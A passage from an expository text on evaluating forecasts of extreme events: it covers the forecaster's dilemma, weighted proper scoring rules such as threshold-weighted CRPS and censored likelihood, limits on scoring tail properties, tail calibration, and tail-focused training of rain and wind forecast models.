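The flood example counted every night, quiet or stormy, but the public tends to judge forecasters only by the disasters. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the New York Times asked "How did economists get it so wrong?", and the few who had predicted the crisis gained a reputation for unusual foresight. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter, following a trial over their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) collect cases like these and explain that if only catastrophes count towards a forecaster's record, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and a skilled forecaster who doesn't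 exaggerate will look bad.

There is some evidence that this happens among economists. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's 2010 study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasts, in which forecasters who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Why exaggeration wins

The problem remains even if the evaluator starts from a proper score. Let S₀ be a proper score, g the density the forecaster believes and f the density they report. An evaluator who multiplies S₀ by a weight w(y) on the outcome gives the forecaster an expected penalty of

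∫ g(y) w(y) S₀(f, y) dy.

Now let W = ∫ w(y) g(y) dy and h(y) = w(y) g(y)/W. Since h integrates to one, it is also a density, and the expected penalty equals

W ∫ h(y) S₀(f, y) dy.

The forecaster can't affect W. The integral is the expected S₀ penalty when outcomes follow h. Because S₀ is proper, no report does better than f = h, which is proportional to w(y) times the believed density. If S₀ is strictly proper, reporting the believed density is optimal only when the weight is the same for every outcome the forecaster thinks possible.

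Suppose an economist believes the next quarter has a 2% chance of a deep recession, an 8% chance of a mild one and a 90% chance of neither.

| | Deep recession | Mild recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Best report if recessions count nine times as much | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Best report if only recessions count | 20% | 80% | 0% |

In the last row, the economist does best by declaring a recession certain. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast would have an average penalty of 2.80 in recession quarters, compared with 0.50 for the exaggerated one.

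Specialists have made this mistake too. In 2007 Amisano and Giacomini proposed a test that multiplied the logarithmic score by a weight that depended on the outcome. Two papers in 2011 pointed out that a forecaster could get a better score by putting extra probability in the region with more weight, and each offered a replacement.

An evaluator can safely select cases by the forecast, but not by the outcome. For example, the evaluator can take all the quarters in which an economist gave a recession at least a 20% chance and check how many recessions followed, because an honest forecaster's probabilities should match how often recessions occur in any group chosen by the forecast.

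### Weighting the outcome threshold

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, attach the weight to the outcome threshold z instead of the outcome y, an idea that goes back to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

To concentrate on high inflation, an evaluator could set w(z) to 1 above 4% and to 0 below. A quarter with 2% inflation would still count. A forecaster who had given a 30% chance of inflation above 5% would receive a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 at z = 5, so the score also penalizes exaggerated warnings in quiet quarters. The score stays proper for any non-negative weight because it is a weighted sum of Brier scores.

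The threshold-weighted CRPS is easy to calculate. *Weighted scoring rules*, a guide to the scoringrules software, describes a result by Allen and colleagues that this score equals the ordinary CRPS after a transformation of both the forecast and the outcome. When the weight is 1 above a level r and 0 below, the transformation raises every value below r to r. The score therefore ignores how a forecast spreads its probability below r, but still depends on the total probability there.

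Gneiting and Ranjan's other score puts the weight on probability levels. The quantile F⁻¹(α) is the value that the outcome will stay below with probability α, according to the forecast. The penalty for a quantile forecast q is

QS_α(q, y) = 2 (1{y < q} − α)(q − y),

and the quantile-weighted CRPS adds these up with a weight v(α):

qwCRPS(F, y) = ∫₀¹ v(α) QS_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα.

If a forecaster puts the 95% quantile of inflation at 3% and inflation turns out to be 5%, the penalty at that level is 2 × 0.95 × 2 = 3.8. If inflation turns out to be 1%, the penalty is only 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2.

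Setting v(α) to 1 for α above 0.95 and to 0 below makes the score depend only on the top 5% of each forecast. But one forecaster's top 5% may start at 3% inflation and another's at 6%, so the score covers a different range of inflation for each. This suits a user who wants to know how bad the worst 5% of cases will be, wherever they begin, but it is less suitable when the dangerous level is fixed. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, give the example of the Bank of England, which must write an open letter to the Chancellor if inflation goes above 3% or below 1%.

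### Conditional and censored likelihood

The other replacement came from Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, who adapted the logarithmic score. For a weight between 0 and 1, let m = ∫ w(z) f(z) dz. If the weight is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, m is simply the probability that the forecast gives to the region. The conditional likelihood score is

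CL(F, y) = −w(y) log(f(y)/m),

and the censored likelihood score is

CSL(F, y) = −w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − m).

Neither score depends on the shape of the forecast outside the region. The conditional score is also unaffected by m, the total forecast probability inside the region, because dividing by m removes differences in that total.

In the recession example, suppose the honest forecast gives probabilities of 2%, 8% and 90% to a deep recession, a mild recession and no recession, while an alarmist forecast gives 10%, 40% and 50%. With recession as the region, both forecasts give a deep recession one fifth of the total recession probability. Both therefore receive a conditional score of −log 0.2 = 1.61 when a deep recession occurs, −log 0.8 = 0.22 when a mild one occurs, and zero otherwise. The conditional score cannot distinguish an economist who gives recession a 10% chance from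 one who gives it a 50% chance. The censored score can, because it penalizes the alarmist by −log 0.5 = 0.69 in each quarter without a recession. If the honest probabilities are right, the censored score averages 0.375 for the honest forecast and 0.743 for the alarmist one.

The two scores differ by exactly the logarithmic score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome lands in the region. Holzmann and Klar generalize this by applying any strictly proper score to the forecast conditional on being in the region, then adding a strictly proper score for that yes-or-no question. The sum measures how well a forecast predicts both how often extremes occur and how large they are.

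All this requires a full predictive distribution. If an economist says only "2% growth", we can't tell what they expected if there were a recession, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the scoring of single-number forecasts.

### The extremist and the American economy

Lerch and colleagues first demonstrated the dilemma on simulated data. In each of 10,000 cases, the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ itself varies across cases with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ and gives the correct distribution. The "unconditional" forecaster gives the standard normal distribution every time, which is calibrated but useless for telling cases apart, like forecaster B's 0.0059. The "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to it in the forecast.

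| Forecaster | CRPS | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 2.205 |

When forecasts are scored only on outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, the extremist wins, but both proper weighted scores rank the extremist last. The extremist wins because even the perfect forecaster can foresee only a third of the variation in outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecasts are centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, so the extremist's are slightly closer. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, so it should be larger for recessions and earthquakes than for tomorrow's temperature. The threshold-weighted CRPS barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional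 one, but the censored score does so more clearly.

Lerch and colleagues then compared four models of US growth and inflation over 106 quarters, from the start of 1985 to the middle of 2011. The simpler type, an autoregression, predicts each variable from its own recent values. A multivariate version predicts growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month interest rate together. Each type had a fixed version and one whose coefficients and volatility could change over time. They counted quarterly growth below 0.1% and quarterly inflation above 0.98% as extreme, so the restricted scores used only about a tenth of the quarters. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts one quarter ahead (lower is better).

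| Model | Growth: all quarters | Growth: extremes only | Growth: threshold-weighted | Inflation: all quarters | Inflation: extremes only | Inflation: threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Autoregression, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Multivariate, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.026 |
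| Multivariate, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The changing autoregression was best for both variables when all quarters were scored. On the extremes alone, it scored worse than the fixed autoregression for growth and worse than both fixed models for inflation. Lerch and colleagues describe the fixed autoregression as best for both variables on the extremes, but their inflation figures favour the fixed multivariate model in three of four comparisons. The fixed models generally gave wider ranges, which probably helped them on the extremes, because too wide a range worsens the score mainly in ordinary quarters. The changing autoregression was best again under the threshold-weighted CRPS.

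The restricted scores also made all four models appear to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe. For the fixed autoregression, the restricted CRPS fell from 0.214 at one quarter to 0.157 at four. Its threshold-weighted CRPS rose from 0.026 to 0.032, as expected.

About ten extreme quarters provide little evidence for ranking models in the tail. Without weights, most tests of the changing autoregression against the fixed one gave p-values between 0.00 and 0.06. The p-values were generally larger with the threshold-weighted CRPS, so weighting the tail may make it harder to find the better forecast.

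### The dispute over statistical power

Economists usually compare two forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. Its statistic is

t = √n × (mean score of F − mean score of G)/σ̂,

where n is the number of cases and σ̂ is an estimate of the variability of the score differences. If t is beyond about ±1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference.

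Lerch and colleagues argue from a theorem of Neyman and Pearson (1933) that weighting may not increase power. Suppose that one of two densities, f₀ or f₁, is the true one and the outcomes are independent. For any given rate of false positives, the most powerful test rejects f₀ when

Σ log f₁(yᵢ) − Σ log f₀(yᵢ)

is large enough. This is the difference between the two unweighted logarithmic scores. A weighted score throws away some of the information in that sum, so it can't do better.

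In earlier simulations by Diks and colleagues, power seemed to increase as the region moved further into the tail, but they had also enlarged the sample each time to keep an average of five observations in the region. Lerch and colleagues repeated the exercise and found that the unweighted logarithmic score did about as well on the same data, and much better in one-sided tests at extreme thresholds.

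The paper also compares pairs of forecasts that are both wrong, a case the theorem doesn't cover. It uses a normal distribution, a distribution with the same left half but a heavier right tail, and an equal mixture of the two. When the truth was normal, weighted tests correctly favored the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more often as the threshold rose. But when the truth was heavy-tailed, they favored the mixture over the normal forecast less often as the threshold rose, and eventually began to favor the normal forecast by mistake.

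This second result matters for rare events, which may not occur in the sample at all. If no outcome passes the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score both favour whichever forecast gave the tail less probability. An event with a 1% chance each quarter has a 37% chance of not happening in 100 quarters. In every such sample, a forecaster who said 0.1% would beat one who correctly said 1%. The correct forecast still scores better on average, but with a very high threshold this advantage may take a long time to show.

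Holzmann and Klar reply that the experiments by Lerch and colleagues don't test what weighting is for. A bank that cares about large losses wants to ignore a model's mistakes about gains, but every forecast in those experiments had the correct left half, so there were no irrelevant mistakes to ignore. Holzmann and Klar simulated 100 outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compared two wrong forecasts. One was correct for positive values but had too heavy a left tail, and the other was its mirror image. Because the two are equally wrong overall, the unweighted logarithmic score can't separate them, and tests using it favored the first only about 2.5% of the time. Tests using the censored score, with positive values as the region of interest, favored the first about 60% of the time. Results were similar in a smoothed version where neither forecast was exactly right anywhere.

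The two sides are answering different questions. The Neyman–Pearson theorem concerns which whole distribution is true, but for someone who only wants to know which forecast is right within a region, many distributions are equally good answers. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, showed that the best test for this narrower question uses the difference in censored likelihood scores. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend the Neyman–Pearson theorem to prove that a test based on the censored likelihood ratio is uniformly most powerful, meaning no other test with the same false positive rate has more power in any of the situations considered. They also show that the conditional score has no such test.

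For their real-data evidence, Holzmann and Klar used daily returns on the S&P 500 and Deutsche Bank shares from 2009 to 2016. They fitted GARCH models, in which the size of recent price movements determines the spread of the next day's forecast. One version assumed normal shocks, another a symmetric distribution with heavier tails (Student's t), and a third allowed that distribution to be skewed. All three were a slightly poor fit for the Deutsche Bank data. The table compares the skewed and symmetric heavy-tailed versions on 1,533 days of Deutsche Bank returns. Positive values of the Diebold–Mariano statistic mean the skewed model scored better.

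| Region of interest | Logarithmic or censored score | CRPS or threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| All returns (no weighting) | −0.61 | −0.70 |
| −3% or below | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| −1% or below | 2.30 | 1.22 |
| 0% or below | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| 0% or above | −2.10 | −1.88 |
| 1% or above | −1.49 | −1.49 |
| 3% or above | −1.76 | −1.11 |

Without weights, the models look about equally good. With weights, the skewed model is ahead in every row for losses and behind in every row for gains, a difference that an overall score hides. Holzmann and Klar conclude that a risk manager should use the skewed model, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Only two of the twelve weighted statistics pass 1.96, and neither is for losses of 3% or more, the region they consider most important for risk management. About 150 days had losses that large.

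In the S&P 500 results, the symmetric heavy-tailed model clearly beat the normal one on the unweighted logarithmic score, with a statistic of 3.06, but its advantage in the tails was limited to losses. On the censored score, the statistic was 2.13 in its favour for losses of 1% or more and 1.55 against it for gains of 1% or more. De Punder and colleagues compared several ways of weighting scores by using them to narrow down lists of candidate models for financial, inflation and climate data. Censored scores usually left fewer models.

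## Extreme rain and wind in Europe and the limits of tail scores

The threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score compare forecasts above a threshold that at least some outcomes have passed. Dam engineers and insurers often need to go further, to rainfall that no gauge has recorded, so they must assume how quickly the probabilities fall beyond the data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that evaluators can't rely on any proper score to check that assumption, because a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Taillardat and colleagues had already shown this for the weighted CRPS.

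### A tiny share of a heavier tail

Suppose daily rainfall at a gauge exceeds x mm with probability e^(−x/10). Call this true distribution G. Another distribution, H, has the same mean of 10 mm but a heavier tail, with an exceedance probability of (1 + x/10)^(−2). A forecaster reports a mixture of the two,

F_λ = (1 − λ)G + λH,

with λ = 0.001, so only a thousandth of the forecast comes from H.

| Rain in a day | True probability | Forecast probability |
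|---|---|---|
| Above 50 mm | 1 in 148 | 1 in 148 |
| Above 100 mm | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 18,600 |
| Above 150 mm | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 237,000 |
| Above 200 mm | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 441,000 |

At 200 mm the forecast probability is about 1,100 times too high, and the ratio grows without limit beyond that. Yet the expected CRPS is 5 mm for the true distribution and only 0.00000026 mm worse for the mixture, a difference of one part in 19 million.

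The proof for other scores uses the same mixture. Let S(P, Q) again be the expected penalty for reporting P when outcomes follow Q. If outcomes follow F_λ, the forecaster who reports F_λ expects

S(F_λ, F_λ) = (1 − λ)S(F_λ, G) + λS(F_λ, H).

Because the score is proper, this can't be more than S(G, F_λ), the penalty for reporting G instead. For the same reason, S(F_λ, H) can't be less than S(H, H). Putting the two inequalities together and rearranging gives

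S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The left side is how much worse the mixture scores than the truth. The bracket on the right doesn't depend on λ, so the bound shrinks to zero as λ does. But the mixture has H's kind of tail for every λ above zero, because far enough out, even a thousandth of H's tail is larger than G's. The argument holds only if the expected scores are finite and mixtures of possible forecasts also count as possible forecasts.

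Statisticians often summarise the far tail with a tail index ξ, also called the extreme value index, though some use its reciprocal. When ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding x eventually falls roughly like x^(−1/ξ), so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. G has ξ = 0 and H has ξ = 0.5. Every mixture of them has ξ = 0.5, the larger of the two values. Brehmer and Strokorb call any quantity that behaves this way a max-functional. Another example is the upper endpoint, the largest value that can occur.

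Asking forecasters for ξ alone and scoring that number also fails. Suppose some score made the true ξ the uniquely best report. Reporting 0 would then have a lower expected penalty than reporting 0.5 when outcomes follow G, and a higher one when they follow H. The difference between the two expected penalties changes linearly as λ goes from 0 to 1, so the two reports must tie for some mixture in between. But the true index of that mixture is 0.5, so reporting 0.5 should have the lower expected penalty, and no such score can exist. The variance can't be scored on its own either, but it can be scored together with the mean. For max-functionals, Brehmer and Strokorb prove that under mild conditions no finite list of additional, well-behaved numbers is enough.

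### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns the limit, but many forecast users care about a particular level. Forecasting the true probability of "more than 100 mm" still gives the best expected Brier score, and evaluators can still use the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare two forecasts over any range they choose. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles and expected shortfall, an average over the worst cases, are easier to score than the tail index.

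Some statisticians doubt that the theorem matters much, even for tails. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, point out that the same argument applies to the variance. Mixing in a tiny share of a very spread-out distribution can make a forecast's variance arbitrarily large while hardly changing its score, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. With n observations and a share λ so small that nλ is well below one, the data contain almost no information to distinguish the mixture from the truth. In the rainfall example, fifty years of daily records would include about 18 days from H if the forecast were right, but the chance that any of them passed 100 mm would be only about 14%.

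Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, also see no conclusive practical implications. They argue that the altered tail in Taillardat's construction may begin too far out for anyone ever to observe, and that an evaluator can move a weighted score's threshold outward to where the tails differ. The second argument is only partly convincing. With the threshold at 200 mm, the mixture's threshold-weighted CRPS is 1.7% worse than the best possible, which might be detectable with enough cases, but rain at this gauge exceeds 200 mm only about once in 1.3 million years.

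They also tried estimating a tail index from 1,000 simulated values, drawn from a mixture of a normal distribution with mean 2 and a heavy-tailed distribution with ξ = 0.5. When they treated the mean as known, both the CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS located ξ. When the mean and ξ were both unknown, the CRPS located only the mean and the weighted score located only ξ. So a weighted score can help to estimate a tail index. But every candidate had the correct formula, which links the far tail to the values just above the threshold, and the candidates included none of the mixtures that cause trouble in the theorem. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think a score can show whether the formula is right, which a dam engineer has to assume.

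Using several scores at once doesn't help much. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) consider a collection of proper scores in which, when G is the true distribution, every heavier-tailed forecast has a worse expected score than G by at least some fixed amount on at least one score. They prove that the collection's penalties must then have no upper limit when a heavier-tailed distribution is true and the forecaster reports G. Such a collection could at most sort tails into right and wrong. It couldn't rank two imperfect forecasts, and ranking them is the main reason for using scores.

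### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail directly. The usual check for ordinary calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the observed value y. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the PIT values are below 0.1, half are below 0.5, and so on.

This check can miss large errors in the tail. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On a random half of days, the forecaster spreads the probability evenly from −1 to 1, and on the other half from 0 to 2. The PIT values are then spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 on the first set of days and between 0 and 0.5 on the second, so they look perfect when combined. But the forecaster gives values above 0.9 a probability of 5% on the first set of days and 55% on the second, which averages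 30%, while the true probability is 10%.

Tail calibration has two parts. The first is occurrence, or how often the outcome exceeds a high threshold t. To check it, an analyst divides the number of exceedances by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above one means the forecasts gave exceedances too little probability.

The other part is severity, meaning how far the outcome goes beyond t once it has passed it. The forecast distribution of the excess is

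F_t(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)).

For each outcome y above t, the analyst calculates z = F_t(y − t), the PIT value for the excess. These values should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The diagnostic plot combines the two parts. For every u between 0 and 1, it shows

R_t(u) = (number of exceedances with z ≤ u)/(sum of forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

A tail-calibrated forecast gives a line close to the diagonal, R_t(u) = u. Suppose the forecast probabilities of more than 10 mm of rain add up to 20 over a season, but 30 days pass 10 mm, and only 6 of those have an excess below the forecast median. The line is then at 6/20 = 0.3 when u = 0.5, where it should be 0.5, and ends at 30/20 = 1.5, where it should be 1. The forecaster expected fewer heavy falls than occurred and expected them to be smaller than they were. If 10 of the 30 excesses had been below the median, the line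 would have crossed the diagonal at u = 0.5 despite both errors. A single point therefore can't show that a forecast is calibrated, and it helps to plot the frequency and size of the excesses separately alongside the full line.

Forecasts need to be checked for both the occurrence and the severity of exceedances. A forecaster who doubles the true probability of every outcome beyond t gets the severity right and the occurrence wrong. A forecaster can also get the occurrence right on average and the severity wrong. This can happen when the spread of outcomes changes from day to day and the forecaster's estimate of it varies independently. Exceedances mostly happen on days when the true spread is large, but the forecaster is no more likely to predict large excesses on those days than on others.

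A tail-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, like forecaster B in the flood example. Allen and colleagues simulate outcomes from an exponential distribution whose mean varies from case to case. An "ideal" forecaster knows the mean, a "climatological" forecaster always gives the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" gives 1.4 times the true mean. The extremist fails the tail check, but the other two pass. If we sort the cases into groups using information available beforehand and draw the plot for each group, the climatological forecaster fails too. This suggests preferring the forecast that stays tail calibrated when the groups use more information, though Allen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no way to rank forecasts that are all miscalibrated or that rest on different kinds of information.

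Their formal definition concerns the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome, but any real plot uses thresholds that the data have exceeded, so it can't detect the rainfall mixture above any more than a score can. Its advantage is that it shows the tail separately, along with the direction of the error, whereas an average score combines occurrence, severity and discrimination into one number.

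### Rain at 112 stations

Allen and colleagues tested the method on one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. The forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its weather model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble.

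They compared the raw ensemble with three smooth distributions. The first was a logistic distribution with the ensemble's mean and spread. The other two came from post-processing models, which correct an ensemble's systematic errors using past forecasts and observations. One used a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians developed for maxima and which allows heavier tails. Both models were fitted by minimising the CRPS over twenty years of past forecasts. The thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm correspond to roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of observed rain.

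| Forecast | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Too narrow, and too wet on average | Poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed ensemble | Worse than the raw ensemble | Better than the raw ensemble |
| Post-processed, logistic | Good | Poor, with too light a tail |
| Post-processed, GEV | Good | Good |

The logistic model's average CRPS was about 1% better than the GEV model's. A weather service that chose by the CRPS and then checked ordinary calibration would have kept the logistic model and given its users unreliable probabilities of heavy rain. The comparison used the unweighted CRPS, so it doesn't show whether a tail-weighted score would have led to the better choice.

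The statistical tests support the GEV model less clearly than the plots do. At 10 and 15 mm, every other method had p-values of practically zero for both occurrence and severity.

| Threshold | GEV model: occurrence, p-value | GEV model: severity, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The GEV model fails one of the two tests at each threshold at the usual 5% level. However, the tests treat all cases as independent, and a single storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small. With so many cases, a test can also reject a forecast for an error too small to matter. There is strong evidence that the GEV model is much better than its rivals, but only weak evidence that its tail is exactly right. Also, 15 mm in a day is not especially dangerous. About 400 cases exceeded it, and far fewer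 would exceed the 100 mm at which the Sydney warning service begins.

### Training forecasts on the tail

Since the logistic model was fitted with the CRPS, one possible remedy is to fit models with a score that gives the tail more weight. The choice of score matters because real models can't reproduce the true distribution exactly, so each score leads to a different compromise in the fit. If a model could reproduce it exactly, the choice among strictly proper scores would make little difference given enough data, because they all have the same optimum.

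Wessel and colleagues tried this on wind speeds at 124 British stations, using 48-hour forecasts from the Met Office's 18-member ensemble. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following fifteen months. Each forecast was a normal or logistic distribution cut off at zero, since wind speed can't be negative. Its centre depended on the ensemble mean and its width on the ensemble's spread, with adjustments for the season. They grouped the stations into four clusters with similar wind climates to get enough strong winds for training.

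They first trained a model with an improper score, the CRPS multiplied by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed. They adapted the weighting from a scheme that other researchers had designed for single-number rain forecasts. On the windiest tenth of cases, this model's CRPS was 26% better than that of a normally trained model. But its Brier score for whether the wind would be that strong was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often, as the extremist did in the simulations by Lerch and colleagues.

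The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this because it is proper. Training with the threshold at each station's 80th percentile improved that score on the test data by about 0.8% on average, and training with it at the 90th percentile improved the score by about 1.3%. The best cluster gained about 2.5%. Tail calibration also improved at thresholds above the 90th percentile. A model usually did best near the threshold used in its training, and every model did less well near the 99th percentile.

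The improvement came with worse forecasts of ordinary winds. With the 90th percentile as the threshold, the CRPS over all wind speeds became 3.64% worse for the normal distribution and 2.85% worse for the logistic. Across clusters and thresholds, the overall loss grew almost linearly with the gain in the tail. The percentages understate the difference between the two, because the threshold-weighted CRPS is only one part of the full CRPS, so 1.3% of it is a smaller amount, in metres per second, than 3.64% of the whole. The trade-off makes sense only for someone who cares much more about strong winds than about the rest, such as a drone operator who can't fly above a certain wind speed.

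Wessel and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the cost. One is to train on a weighted sum,

CRPS + γ × threshold-weighted CRPS.

With γ = 20, wind speeds above the threshold count 21 times as much as those below. For the normal distribution, this weighting kept nearly all of the gain in the tail while cutting the overall loss from 3.64% to 1.58%. For the logistic distribution, the loss fell from 2.85% to 1.75%.

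The other approach is to train two models separately and average their predictive distributions. Giving 60% of the weight to the model trained on the CRPS and 40% to the one trained on the tail kept most of the tail improvement and avoided most of the loss. The forecaster can change these weights later without retraining, but averaging always makes the forecasts more spread out. A simple scheme that varied the weights according to how close the ensemble mean was to the threshold did not substantially improve on the fixed 60/40 split.

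The method also needs a lot of data. Training on a single station brought little benefit, and consistent gains appeared only when a model learned from many stations at once. A threshold at the 90th percentile required more stations than one at the 80th. Training a model on truly rare winds would require much more data, or a lower threshold and the hope that the improvement extends to stronger winds.

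### Penalising a miscalibrated tail

A better weighted score doesn't guarantee tail calibration, because a model can earn it by improving discrimination instead. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, therefore added a direct penalty. They minimised

CRPS + γ × tail miscalibration,

where tail miscalibration is the average distance between the line R_t(u) and the diagonal. In the journal version of the paper, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) combine occurrence and severity in a slightly different formula, which they consider easier to interpret and better suited to training.

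They used the same British stations, with forecasts 72 hours ahead and a fixed threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. They tried the penalty on a simple regression model like those in the earlier wind study, on a neural network that outputs the centre and width of a normal distribution, and on a generative network that produces a sample of possible wind speeds without assuming any standard curve. When trained on the CRPS alone, none of the three was tail calibrated, even the more flexible networks. The regression model's tail was too heavy, and the generative network's was too light.

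The table gives the 2025 version's results for γ = 5, as percentage improvements over training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers mean the forecasts became worse.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Tail penalty | −4.8 | −1.2 | −187 | 65 |
| Regression | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.1 | −14 | 45 |
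| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1 | −0.7 | −16 | 2 |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 49 |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0 | −2.0 | −42 | 57 |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 49 |

The regression model's overall calibration deteriorated by 187%, but it was good to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. The tail penalty also made the threshold-weighted CRPS worse for all three models, so the forecasts of strong winds became more reliable but less accurate. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead brought most or all of the improvement in tail calibration, with much less deterioration elsewhere. The two additions are on different scales, so γ = 5 doesn't give them equal weight, and a smaller tail penalty might compare better. On these figures, though, the weighted score is the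 safer choice.

The researchers also trained each kind of network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions of the neural network had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. A developer who trained one network and checked only its CRPS would have left its tail calibration to chance. Both additions made the 100 versions much more alike. The tail penalty helped the worst versions most and could slightly harm those that were already good, which is why the average improvement was only 2%.

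A further test penalised only errors in severity. The network satisfied the penalty by moving probability above the threshold until the excesses had the right distribution. As a result, it greatly overpredicted how often strong winds would occur, and every other measure became much worse.

### Places with different extremes

Both wind studies pool stations with quite different climates, as do most large evaluations. Pooling is a problem for the CRPS and its weighted versions because they are in the units of the outcome, so they penalize the same relative error more where values are larger.

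Suppose the rain on wet days follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm in a dry town and 25 mm in a wet one. If the true mean is m and a forecaster uses the right curve with mean m′, the expected CRPS is worse than the best possible by

(m − m′)²/(2(m + m′)).

Forecasting 10 mm for the dry town, twice the true mean, brings a penalty of 0.83 mm, the same as forecasting 35 mm for the wet town, which is only 40% too high. A model that is 50% too high in the wet town receives a penalty of 1.25 mm, so an average over the two towns would favour the model that doubles the dry town's rain over this one.

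Ólafsdóttir and colleagues simulated two sites whose extremes followed GEV distributions of the same shape, one with twice the scale of the other. Even when they set each threshold at the site's own 90th percentile, the average threshold-weighted CRPS was still more sensitive to errors at the site with larger extremes.

Their alternative divides the error by the forecast's own spread in the tail. Let v(x) raise any value below the threshold to the threshold, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Written as a penalty, the scaled weighted CRPS is

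E|v(X) − v(y)| / E|v(X) − v(X′)| + ½ log E|v(X) − v(X′)|.

With the division alone, forecasters could improve their scores by widening their distributions. The logarithm offsets this, so the score remains proper. In the example of the two towns, with no threshold, doubling the mean worsens the score by 0.180 in either town, and exaggerating it by 40% worsens the score by 0.049.

Suppose a forecast's centre or width is off by a small fraction k of the true scale σ. The expected loss is roughly proportional to k²σ under the CRPS, but to k² alone under the logarithmic score. Bolin and Wallin, who introduced the idea in 2023, call this lack of dependence on σ local scale invariance. Local tail-scale invariance requires it only for the distribution of outcomes above a high threshold, and doesn't account for the chance of passing a common threshold, which also depends on the scale. The scaled weighted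 CRPS and the censored likelihood score both have this weaker property, but the threshold-weighted CRPS doesn't. In the two-site simulation, the scaled score penalised errors at both sites about equally, even when the errors were large.

Changing the score can also change which forecaster wins. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reused the simulation with ideal, climatological and extremist forecasters, this time with an extremist whose mean was 1.8 times too large. The climatological forecaster's CRPS was 14% worse than the ideal forecaster's and the extremist's was 23% worse. Under the scaled CRPS, the order reversed, at 13.7% and 12.7%. (Their text describes the two orders the other way round from their table.)

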